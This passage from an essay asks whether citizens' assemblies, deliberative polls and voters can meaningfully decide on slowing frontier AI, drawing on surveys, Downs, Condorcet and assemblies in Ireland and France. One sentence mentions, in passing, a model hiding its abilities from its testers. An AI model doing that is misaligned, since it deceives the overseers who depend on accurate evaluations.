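An event at Harvard University in March 2026 moved people in the other direction. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why he thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected in advance. The audience asked questions at the end.

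Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, so it could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

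The event most influenced the people who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. After little more than an hour with one persuasive advocate, the newcomers also became noticeably more confident in their answers.

Unlike a mini-public, this audience had chosen to come, and 93 percent of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin challenged Soares, but nobody on stage had come to argue the opposite case at the same length. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may also have given higher estimates because they felt the speaker wanted them to.

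These studies suggest that discussion does not inherently make people more relaxed or more alarmed about AI. Norwegians became more supportive after talking about sick leave and refugees, Bostonians became more frightened after talking about extinction, and the small groups in "GM Nation?" became warier as they learned. The outcome seems to depend heavily on what people discuss and who informs them, so results about chatbots are a poor guide to what citizens would decide about frontier AI.

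### Has anyone asked citizens about a slowdown?

Nobody seems to have asked a mini-public chosen by lot whether companies should slow or pause frontier AI. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since the democratic argument for a slowdown depends on what people would think after studying that question. One reason may be that organizers prefer topics on which their sponsor can act. Snohomish County, for example, can change how it uses AI but has no power over how fast OpenAI develops it.

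The global citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang want is still a proposal. In Britain, a meeting of stakeholders led to a recommendation that the government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

The members of the Swiss assembly could have raised the idea of slowing AI down themselves. In the preamble to their report, they observed that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics," but they concluded that politicians should act faster. None of their 20 proposals would slow AI down, and two would increase AI research or give it lasting funding.

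This is weak evidence that informed citizens would reject a slowdown. In the survey before the assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Members may never have discussed a pause, or they may have thought a small country had no control over the pace of AI development.

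The closest thing to a deliberation on a pause was a series of five weekly sessions on the risks of AI, which a group called Project Save the World held from October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* says that the group would ideally pause AI development until developers could build in safer goals, but considered this unrealistic for practical and economic reasons. In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one member complains that even the most knowledgeable people say "Let's stop it!" without suggesting a feasible way to do so. The participants volunteered because they cared about the subject, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But they did consider whether a pause would be good separately from whether anyone could make it happen, while most polls combine the two questions.

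A deliberative poll on a slowdown could also ask those questions separately and offer participants several options, such as carrying on as now, requiring safety tests before training, or negotiating an international pause. The briefing would have to include the drawbacks that ordinary polls leave out. On the same assumption as before about how closely people's answers match, the organizers would need about 550 participants and 550 controls to reduce the margin of error on the effect to five points. Meta's 2023 forum had almost three times as many participants.

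Such a poll wouldn't need a slowdown to give it time, either. The Swiss organizers published their report three months after the assembly, and Stanford published its results six months after Meta's 2023 forum. A slowdown would mainly help keep the briefing up to date until somebody could act on the results.

### Who accepts the invitation?

Selection by lot gives everyone on the list the same chance of an invitation, but most of those invited decline. In Norway the researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207, fewer than one in 100. Participants were similar to everyone else in sex and income, but 61 percent had higher education, compared with 37 percent of the whole sample, and 81 percent had voted in the last election, compared with 69 percent. People over 70 were underrepresented. The researchers recalculated their results with weights for age, sex and county and found almost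 no difference, but those weights did not correct for education or voting, where the participants were least typical.

Meta's participants came from the polling company YouGov's panels, which people join by choice. About a third of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed in 2023 were interested in the forum, and 39 percent of those it invited took part. So only about one in eight of those interviewed would have taken part if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested. The controls had also expressed interest, which makes the comparison fairer. But 74 percent of them completed the final survey, which takes much less effort than a weekend of discussion, so the participants were probably keener. Chang and colleagues describe their weighted results as generalizable to each country's population, which seems too confident because weights for age, sex and education can't correct for how interested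 people are in AI.

The Swiss lottery reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Among the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 44 percent had a university-level education, compared with 49 percent of the volunteers and 37.5 percent of the 40 people in the final assembly. People on the political right were less willing to take part. They made up 11 percent of respondents, 7 percent of volunteers and 8 percent of the assembly. The organizers think some people didn't even answer the questionnaire because they didn't feel familiar enough with AI.

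If deliberation makes graduates warm to AI more than other people do, a group with too many graduates will exaggerate the effect. Arnesen, Tai and Serban say in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is an open question whether different kinds of people react differently to deliberation.

Open invitations have the same problem to a greater degree. In May 2026 California invited all its residents to give their views on AI online. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the themes with the strongest support were making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. These may well be most Californians' priorities, but they could also be specific to the people who chose to respond. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged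 California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a planned second stage, in which a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would discuss the ideas in live forums.

### Who writes the briefing?

Participants rely heavily on what the organizers tell them, so outsiders usually check the briefing material. An advisory committee vetted the briefing for Meta's 2023 forum. Reviewers for the 2025 forum on AI agents included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two nonprofits that don't sell AI.

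A sponsor's choice of topic can favor the sponsor even when the briefing is balanced. Meta's participants could say whether a chatbot should use emotional language, but not whether Meta should build more powerful models.

The Swiss assembly faced a milder version of the problem. Marcel Salathé, who gave the opening lecture, co-directs the EPFL AI Center, which organized the assembly and helped pay for it. In one proposal, members asked for long-term funding for AI research and gave EPFL and the Apertus project as examples. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions that EPFL helped build Apertus, a Swiss AI model. Members may have thought the money would be well spent, and they gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But a speaker's bias is easier to notice than the absence of speakers with other views.

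Even short texts can affect people's answers. The invented political statements in Battiston and colleagues' survey moved support for government intervention by about three to seven points. An organizer could test a briefing's influence by giving half the groups a version written by supporters of a slowdown and the other half a version written by opponents. If both halves ended up with similar opinions after discussion and questions to experts, the briefing would matter less than critics fear.

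### Do people just go along with the group?

Some participants may change their answers because the rest of their group disagrees with them. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in two Colorado cities, liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming and two other issues. After the discussions, most groups' views were more extreme and more uniform. But the members of each group were already like-minded, and they had no briefing or experts.

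Deliberative polls assign people to small groups at random, and participants answer the final questionnaire in private. On Stanford's online platform, software also manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet participants. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues later examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency toward uniform or extreme views. Fishkin invented the method, so an independent study would be more convincing, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. Nobody seems to have run the same test on deliberations about AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, which could reflect either learning or conformity.

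Citizens' assemblies are probably more exposed to group pressure because members have to agree on a text. A member who privately wants a pause may drop the point late on the last day, when everyone else is settling the wording. The Swiss members gave high marks for respect and for how the facilitators handled opposing arguments, but this doesn't rule out group pressure, because people who give in politely might also give high marks.

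### Do the changes last?

There is hardly any evidence on whether people keep the opinions about AI that they form in a mini-public. The Norwegian researchers and Meta's partners measured opinions once before and once after their events, and the Swiss exit survey took place at the end of the four days. To show that opinion had matured, researchers would have to ask the same people and the control group again six months later.

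Research on other subjects is somewhat encouraging. In 2019 Fishkin's team brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. About a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and more of them went on to vote. These results show a lasting effect on political engagement, but they don't show that participants' opinions about each policy were stable.

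Even when participants keep their opinions, those opinions can go out of date. A year after Meta's 2023 forum, the organizers held another because AI agents had raised new issues that the first participants hadn't been asked about.

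## Is it realistic to expect voters to learn about technical AI risk?

People in a citizens' assembly have organizers to help them study AI, but almost everyone else would have to learn about it in their own time. Economists have argued since the 1950s that most voters have no good reason to do that, no matter how much depends on the result.

### Why a sensible voter might not bother

The economist Anthony Downs treated political knowledge like anything else that takes time to acquire. As Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, pointed out, a voter who works out which side is better gains from it only if her vote changes who wins. So learning pays only if

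*pB* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that her vote decides the election, *B* is what the better outcome is worth to her, and *C* is the cost of learning enough to recognize it.

Suppose *p* is one in ten million and the better outcome is worth $10,000 to her. The expected return on learning is then a tenth of a cent, which is worth less than a minute of her time. Downs concluded that people who know little about politics aren't necessarily lazy or unpatriotic. They may not learn about an issue because the effort outweighs the expected benefit of one vote, which economists call rational ignorance.

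Higher stakes would hardly increase this voter's incentive to learn. If the wrong AI policy were certain to kill her, and she valued her life at $10 million, learning which policy was wrong would be worth one dollar to her. A well-informed electorate would make everyone safer, but she would get that safety whether or not she read anything herself.

Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up what he called "free" information without trying to, from the car radio or a chat with colleagues. Most people's knowledge of AI risk will probably come this way.

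### Voting for other people's sake

Many voters care about more than their own finances. If a voter thinks the better outcome would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, *B* becomes $300 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it is worth $30,000. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) estimated that a vote in a battleground state could be worth $30,000 to $50,000 to other people, which would make voting a very efficient form of charity.

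A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls to estimate the chance of casting the decisive vote. It was about one in 10 million in the closest states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, and one in 60 million for the average American. Assuming the same $1,000 benefit per person, the average vote would be worth $5,000. A larger electorate doesn't necessarily reduce this value. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) describes a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, in an election either side could win, the chance of one vote deciding it can't be much below one divided by the number of voters. So when the population doubles, that chance may halve, but twice as many people benefit.

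However, the value of a vote isn't the same as the value of learning. Someone who would have chosen the better side anyway gains nothing by studying. If studying raises her chance of choosing it from *q*₀ to *q*₁, it is worth

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *pB*.

Raising her chance from 50 to 60 percent would be worth $3,000 in a battleground state, which easily justifies a weekend of reading. But if she read only one persuasive advocate who was wrong, and her chance fell to 45 percent, the reading would have done $1,500 of damage. With AI, it is hard to know whether the reading has helped or hurt, since people who have studied the risk for years still disagree about it.

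Learning about AI also can't help voters choose between two candidates who would handle it the same way. Downs noted that voters have almost no incentive to learn when parties resemble each other. Many Americans trust neither party on AI, so they may see little difference between them.

The law professor Ilya Somin doubts that even a high chance of casting the deciding vote makes people study the issues. In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, he reports that Americans were very badly informed during the 2000 presidential election, although it was extremely close.

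### Who should decide if voters won't learn?

Voters' ignorance is more of a problem because many of them are confident in false beliefs. The economist Bryan Caplan explains this in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) by arguing that people like some beliefs more than others, and that voters can keep the ones they like because a mistaken vote does them almost no harm. He calls this rational irrationality. A programmer deciding whether to retrain has to be realistic about AI, since a mistake could end his career. When he votes, he can believe that AI is all hype, or that his party's leader has it under control, without suffering for it.

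This is a more serious problem for a slowdown than ordinary ignorance, because extra time can give people more facts but no reason to give up a belief they enjoy. The theory doesn't predict which way voters will err on AI. Caplan thinks the public underrates the benefits of saving labor and is too gloomy about the economy, and both would make people too hostile to AI. But it is also pleasant to believe that nothing terrible will happen, which could lead them to underrate the risks.

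Somin argues for leaving fewer decisions to voters. Modern government does so much, he says, that even well-informed citizens can't follow it all. People choosing a phone or a town to live in have much more reason to learn about their options, because they get what they choose. He therefore favors a smaller government, with more decisions left to individuals and local communities. This approach is reasonable for many decisions about AI, such as whether a family lets its children talk to a chatbot. It fails for superintelligence, because nobody can escape the risk by moving from California to Nevada or canceling a subscription.

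In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man, they would wrong him, and he could fairly demand a new trial. Voters also have power over other people, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent decisions. Everyone could still vote in an epistocracy, with extra votes for those who pass an exam. Or everyone could vote and take a quiz, and the government would then estimate what the public would have chosen with perfect scores, much as Scott Althaus did with survey data. Brennan's argument is strongest for a decision like whether to build superintelligence, which could kill children and foreigners who had no vote.

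### In defense of the uninformed voter

David Estlund accepts that some people would decide better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he rejects epistocracy because nobody can identify those people beyond reasonable doubt, and everyone else could rightly object to being ruled by them. He also worries that a well-educated group may share biases that no exam would detect.

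With AI, some of those biases are easy to guess. The top scorers on an exam about frontier models would include many AI company employees and many people who use the models every day. The exam could therefore give employees extra votes on whether to restrict their own employers. It could also give extra votes to heavy users, who were much less likely than non-users in Annenberg's survey to expect AI to harm the country. Brennan could test general knowledge instead, but a good score would then be weaker evidence of a person's judgment about AI.

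Hélène Landemore makes a more optimistic argument in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She thinks a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the ablest individuals, because very able people often have similar training and get stuck in the same place. But the members have to contribute something relevant. A nurse could tell engineers what happens on a ward when the software fails, which they might never have considered, though she probably couldn't help them work out whether a model was hiding its abilities from its testers.

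Voters may also manage with shortcuts. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 election in which Californians faced five competing measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed people. A similar shortcut would be less useful for AI at the moment. The heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September, so someone who wanted to vote against the companies might not know which side to choose.

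Downs described another shortcut, in which voters judge a government mainly by its performance since the last election. This lets them rely on facts instead of promises, and it works fairly well for inflation or crime. It doesn't work for a disaster that happens only once, because a government that took reckless risks with superintelligence would have a clean record until the catastrophe.

Finally, voters' mistakes may cancel out, as Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992). Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 voters know the right answer and the other 900 guess at random between two answers. About 450 of the guessers will be right, so the 100 informed voters should decide the election for the right answer, by roughly 550 to 450.

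Caplan objects that people don't err at random. If an alarming film or a soothing advertisement leads 60 percent of the 900 uninformed voters to the wrong answer, only 360 of them will be right. Even with the 100 informed voters added, the right answer loses, 460 to 540. Whether mistakes about AI cancel out therefore depends on how many have the same cause.

### What can a majority know?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority would be. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, that all voters are equally likely to choose the right one, and that their mistakes are independent. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) explains that some philosophers have used his result to argue for democracy.

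If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 percent of the time. On average, 510.5 of them will choose correctly, and a majority needs 501. The typical random variation (the standard deviation) is

√(1,001 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 15.8 votes,

so bad luck outweighs that small advantage only about a quarter of the time. In a larger group, luck matters less. But if each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the same arithmetic works against them, and a larger group is more reliably wrong.

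Shared errors break the theorem even when voters are right slightly more often than not. Suppose they all follow the same news. In 55 percent of cases the news is sound and each voter is right 60 percent of the time. In the other 45 percent it is misleading and each is right only 40 percent of the time. Each voter's overall accuracy is still

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51.

A large majority will almost always be right when the news is sound and almost always wrong when it isn't. It is therefore right about as often as the news is sound, or about 55 percent of the time, and adding voters doesn't help.

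| Voters | One voter is right | Majority of 1,001 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, slightly better than chance | 51% | 74% | 98% |
| Independent, slightly worse than chance | 49% | 26% | 2% |
| Following the same news | 51% | 55% | 55% |

Secret ballots don't make voters' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence. In realistic cases, a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

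The theorem doesn't clearly favor the public over experts, either. Eleven independent experts who were each right 60 percent of the time would produce a correct majority about 75 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 1,001 independent citizens. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that defenders of rule by experts can use Condorcet's argument too. But experts also share evidence. If all eleven relied on the same company's safety tests, their majority might be no more reliable than a single expert.

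### Technical questions and value questions

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer. How likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence is a technical question with a right answer, even if nobody knows it. What chance of losing control is acceptable, and for what gain, is a question of values. Two people could agree that the risk was 2 percent and the reward would be a cure for most cancers, yet disagree about whether to go ahead.

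Steingrüber and Baum make a similar distinction within alignment. Engineers must solve the technical problem of getting an AI system to follow a set of constraints, but somebody also has to choose the constraints. Being certain which ones were correct would justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree even about whether such questions have a single correct answer. They see this as a gap in the justification, which supporters of democracy hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone. For example, people might list the considerations that matter to them, and experts could add any that were missing. They are writing about which values to build into AI, but the same gap exists for the decision to build superintelligence.

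*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes that residents have power over a system's objectives and the risks it may run, while experts would set the technical parameters within those limits. Towns can already handle flood walls this way. Engineers estimate that a low wall will overflow once in 50 years and a high one once in 500, and residents decide whether the extra safety is worth higher taxes and a worse view.

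AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk from superintelligence that they can't give voters an agreed estimate. Voters would therefore also have to decide what should happen while the experts don't know, and whether companies should have to prove their systems safe or the government should have to prove them dangerous. These are also questions about values, and voters can answer them without understanding neural networks.

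Voters need to know that AI companies have no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, that experts disagree about the odds of disaster, that a delay might postpone new medicines, and that other countries might not slow down. A person could learn this much in an evening, though deciding what to think about it would take longer. It is realistic to expect many voters to learn these facts if someone presents them, but not to expect them to judge whether a particular safety test is any good.

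### Who would the experts be?

Someone still has to answer the technical questions, and many of the people best able to answer them work for the companies that want to build the systems. *AI for All?* attributes large technology companies' power over AI research to their control of cloud computing, data and talent. Outside researchers often depend on these companies for access to models. An engineer may be honest about a model's dangers and still find it hard to conclude that her employer should stop development.

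Some AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so not all of them favor speed. But even unbiased company researchers would rely on much of the same evidence, because the companies largely design their own safety tests. One outside team with its own tests could therefore add more evidence than another hundred researchers using the existing tests.

Companies can also present value questions as technical ones. For example, whether a model is safe enough to release depends on how much risk people are willing to accept as well as on engineering. Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, warns against letting companies depoliticize their decisions in this way, and wants public debate to cover more questions, including who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress.

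### The case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the enthusiasm for public participation is a mistake. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

1. AI doesn't call for this kind of democratic legitimation.
2. Participation would overlap with the government that already exists.
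3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally shortsighted and creates problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that inspired it.

Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and executives who carry out public decisions more democratic.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) answer several of these objections. They report his view that AI has no pervasive impact of its own, because it is always part of an institution that already has the relevant powers. They reply that social networks and search engines couldn't exist without their algorithms. Superintelligence would be a better counterexample, since it might give its owner powers that no institution has had.

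Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark. Such a law wouldn't mean citizens had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Similarly, a law requiring safety tests wouldn't mean they had agreed to superintelligence.

The objection about resources is harder to answer, because the people with the most to lose from AI may have the least time to attend meetings about it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying them, and asking them to help govern AI instead of helping to design it, because designing it would take more work. They admit that participation will be of limited use to some people, such as those too ill to work, and that others will have to find out what those people need.

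Wielinga and Buijsman think people should have a voice that decision-makers take seriously, even if participation doesn't improve decisions. They describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change its results, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how it worked didn't make it seem fairer. This suggests that being able to change a decision may do more to help people accept it than understanding it does. But the stakes were low, and Wielinga and Buijsman point out that the participants may simply have discovered that they couldn't find a better division.

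Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) offer another reply in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They argue that eight common skeptical arguments rest on misconceptions, though democratizing AI may still have drawbacks. The two sides also don't always mean the same thing by "democratizing AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and democratic control over how it is governed. They prioritize the last, because the public might decide to limit access.

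Himmelreich's objections are convincing against asking the public about every new model, but much weaker against a vote in Congress on whether anyone may build superintelligence, which would use existing institutions. His own proposal would suit a slowdown well, with legislators setting the limits and an accountable agency applying them.

### What would extra time change?

A slowdown wouldn't change *p*, the chance that one vote decides the election, because that depends on how many people vote and how close the election is. It might increase the AI-related part of *B*, the benefit to a voter of their preferred candidate winning, but only if candidates used the time to develop different AI policies. A referendum on AI would increase that benefit more directly.

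Slowing AI development would most clearly affect *C*, because what voters learned would stay current for longer. Suppose it takes 20 hours to understand the state of frontier AI, and the facts change so fast that a voter has to do this twice before an election. If slower development meant she only had to do it once, she would need 20 hours instead of 40. This wouldn't matter to Downs's self-interested voter, who wouldn't spend even one hour, but it might matter to someone who votes for other people's sake. If studying raised her chance of choosing well by ten percentage points and her vote was worth the average $5,000, studying would do $500 worth of good. That is $12.50 per hour if she studies for 40 hours and $25 per hour if she studies for 20.

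Slower AI development would also give "free" information more time to spread. But Downs warned that persuaders pass on only the facts that help their own side, so extra years of one-sided advertising could worsen voters' judgment even while giving them more information.

Institutions can change this calculation much more than extra time can. In an assembly of 41 people, if each of the other 40 is equally likely to vote either way, a member's vote has about a one in eight chance of deciding the result. The organizers also make learning easier by providing a briefing, and they often pay members a fee. The members' effort is still wasted if the government ignores them, so the benefit *B* has to be multiplied by the chance that the government acts on the result. Senators have an even better reason to study, since each has one of 100 votes on a binding law and a staff to do much of the reading.

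Legislators could also reduce *C* for everyone else. Downs observed that when each person hopes others will provide a shared benefit, they usually solve the problem by all agreeing to be forced to contribute. Jury duty compels people to contribute to criminal trials in this way. A law could similarly require AI companies to publish their safety results in plain language and pay for outsiders to check them, so that voters wouldn't have to search for the facts or take a company's word for them. Congress could pass this law without slowing AI development.

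## Can a citizens' assembly authorize a decision for everyone else?

Congress could invite 500 Americans to study frontier AI for a month, pay them and let them question experts. By the end they would hold considered opinions, and perhaps 60 percent would favor a two-year pause. Most of the other 270 million or so adults would never have heard the arguments that persuaded that majority. Whether the vote should carry any weight beyond the assembly depends on what a small group can claim to do on behalf of a large one.

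### What can a small group claim?

James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, thinks that if the group starts out representative of the population, in attitudes as well as in age and income, its final opinions show what everyone would think given the same chance to consider the issue. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that this is a claim about a hypothetical public. The poll doesn't change what the actual public thinks. Fishkin therefore treats the result as a recommendation, which Congress would be free to reject.

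In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, Hélène Landemore argues that assemblies chosen by lot should be able to make laws. Elections favor people who are rich, confident and well connected, whereas a lottery gives a cleaner and a banker the same chance of serving. That chance is tiny, about one in 540,000 for a seat in a 500-member American assembly, but few people ever sit in Congress either. Landemore also wants everyone else to be able to follow the assembly's work and send it proposals. A majority could approve the system once and wouldn't need to approve each member. On her view, an assembly could itself permit or forbid superintelligence if the public had given it that job.

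The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks letting a citizens' assembly decide for everyone else would be a shortcut around democracy. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that people who deliberate change their minds, so their opinions no longer match those of the public they are supposed to resemble. Suppose an assembly of 500 votes 60 to 40 percent to allow superintelligence, and a bus driver in Ohio is against it. The driver hasn't heard the arguments, so she would have to accept the result blindly. She can't even assume that hearing them would have changed her mind, since 40 percent of the members heard them and voted no.

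Lafont believes citizens should be able to endorse, for their own reasons, the laws they obey. That requires persuading the citizens themselves. She still thinks mini-publics can challenge a majority opinion that rests on poor information, warn that politicians are ignoring what people want, or raise an issue before most people have noticed it. An assembly on AI could do all of these by publishing its reasons and starting a debate in the rest of the country.

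One reply to Lafont is that people already defer to legislators without watching their committee hearings. But voters can remove legislators, which they can't do with an assembly that has already disbanded. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) similarly argue that the public needs ways to collectively challenge decisions about AI, to guard against mistaken or arbitrary ones.

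These theories require very different amounts of time. Fishkin's requires a few months to prepare a weekend of discussion. Landemore's requires time to pass a law giving the assembly its powers, and then time for the assembly to work. Lafont's probably requires years, because tens of millions of people would have to hear the arguments and answer them. If superintelligence could arrive sooner than that, her objection is either the best democratic argument for a long slowdown or a standard that no decision about AI can meet.

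### Abortion in Ireland, climate in France

Ireland's constitution had ruled out nearly all abortions since 1983, and only a referendum could change it. The government put the question to a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on it between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing doctors, lawyers and campaigners from both sides. 87 percent voted against keeping the constitutional provision in full, and 64 percent wanted to allow abortion for any reason, though most of those wanted a time limit.

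A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations that autumn and backed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government then published an outline of the law it would propose if repeal passed, so voters knew what law to expect. On May 25, 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose repeal, and parliament passed the law in December.

The assembly itself authorized nothing, and its influence on voters is hard to measure because polls showed that the public already favored a looser law before it met. It probably had more effect on nervous politicians, who learned that ordinary people, after hearing both sides, would go further than most parties had expected.

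In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 67.7 and 73.9 percent voting no, although a citizens' assembly on gender equality had recommended changing the same parts of the constitution. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the votes weren't a clean test of Fishkin's claim, but they do show that the referendum gave everyone else a real chance to refuse.

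France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a much broader task. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot looked for socially fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

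The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, including a tax on large dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. Estimates of how many proposals survived vary widely, depending on whether they include weakened versions. In February 2021, the members gave the government's handling of their work an average of 3.3 out of 10.

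The Irish assembly led to a binding decision partly because it had a narrow question and the constitution already required a referendum. A parliamentary committee was also responsible for turning the assembly's answer into a proposal voters could accept or reject. The French convention relied on a promise that no court could enforce. Its proposals affected much of the economy, so each had its own opponents, and ministers could weaken them one at a time.

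An assembly on AI would therefore do better with a single question, such as whether companies may train models above a certain size before outsiders have tested the previous ones, than with AI policy in general. Some institution would also have to respond by a fixed date. The United States has no national referendums, so at the federal level that institution would be Congress.

### How much power have AI companies handed over?

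Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale, called Democracy Levels, for how much power a company or regulator really transfers to a democratic process. They took inspiration from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. The examples in the last column apply the scale to a company's decision to train a larger model.

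| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets its own schedule |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets | An assembly recommends waiting |
| L2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company vetoes it on grounds or by a procedure fixed in advance | An assembly writes the conditions for training |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company can't veto the conditions |
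| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Every model above a certain size triggers a binding assembly |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | The public can change the trigger |

On this scale, the Irish assembly was at L1, and the referendum that followed was at L3 or higher. Macron's promise sounded like L2, but he hadn't said beforehand on what grounds he could reject a proposal, so in practice the French convention was closer to L1.

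AI companies' consultations have also mostly stayed at L1. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for Claude. Anthropic removed the duplicates, edited the rest slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one clause to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues say this arguably took the company from L0 to L1. They think it could have reached L2 if it had settled in advance how it would edit the principles and decide which to accept.

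Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the research model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one, so public input may improve a model as well as its legitimacy. But she adds that a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, objects that the public's principles influenced only part of one stage of training, and that participants had to take everything else about the model as given.

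OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" program is harder to place, and Ovadya and colleagues don't give it a level. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for collecting the public's views. The program seems to belong at L1 at most, since OpenAI was free to ignore what the prototypes produced. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

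Meta's forums on AI are also at L1, because they only inform its decisions. Meta has gone as far as L4 on content moderation, where its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts should stay up. The board wasn't designed to represent the public, but it shows that a technology company can choose to bind itself.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because a binding process can lock in a bad decision if its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is how safe a model must be before release. The consultations so far have left that decision with the companies.

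### Opening the discussion to thousands

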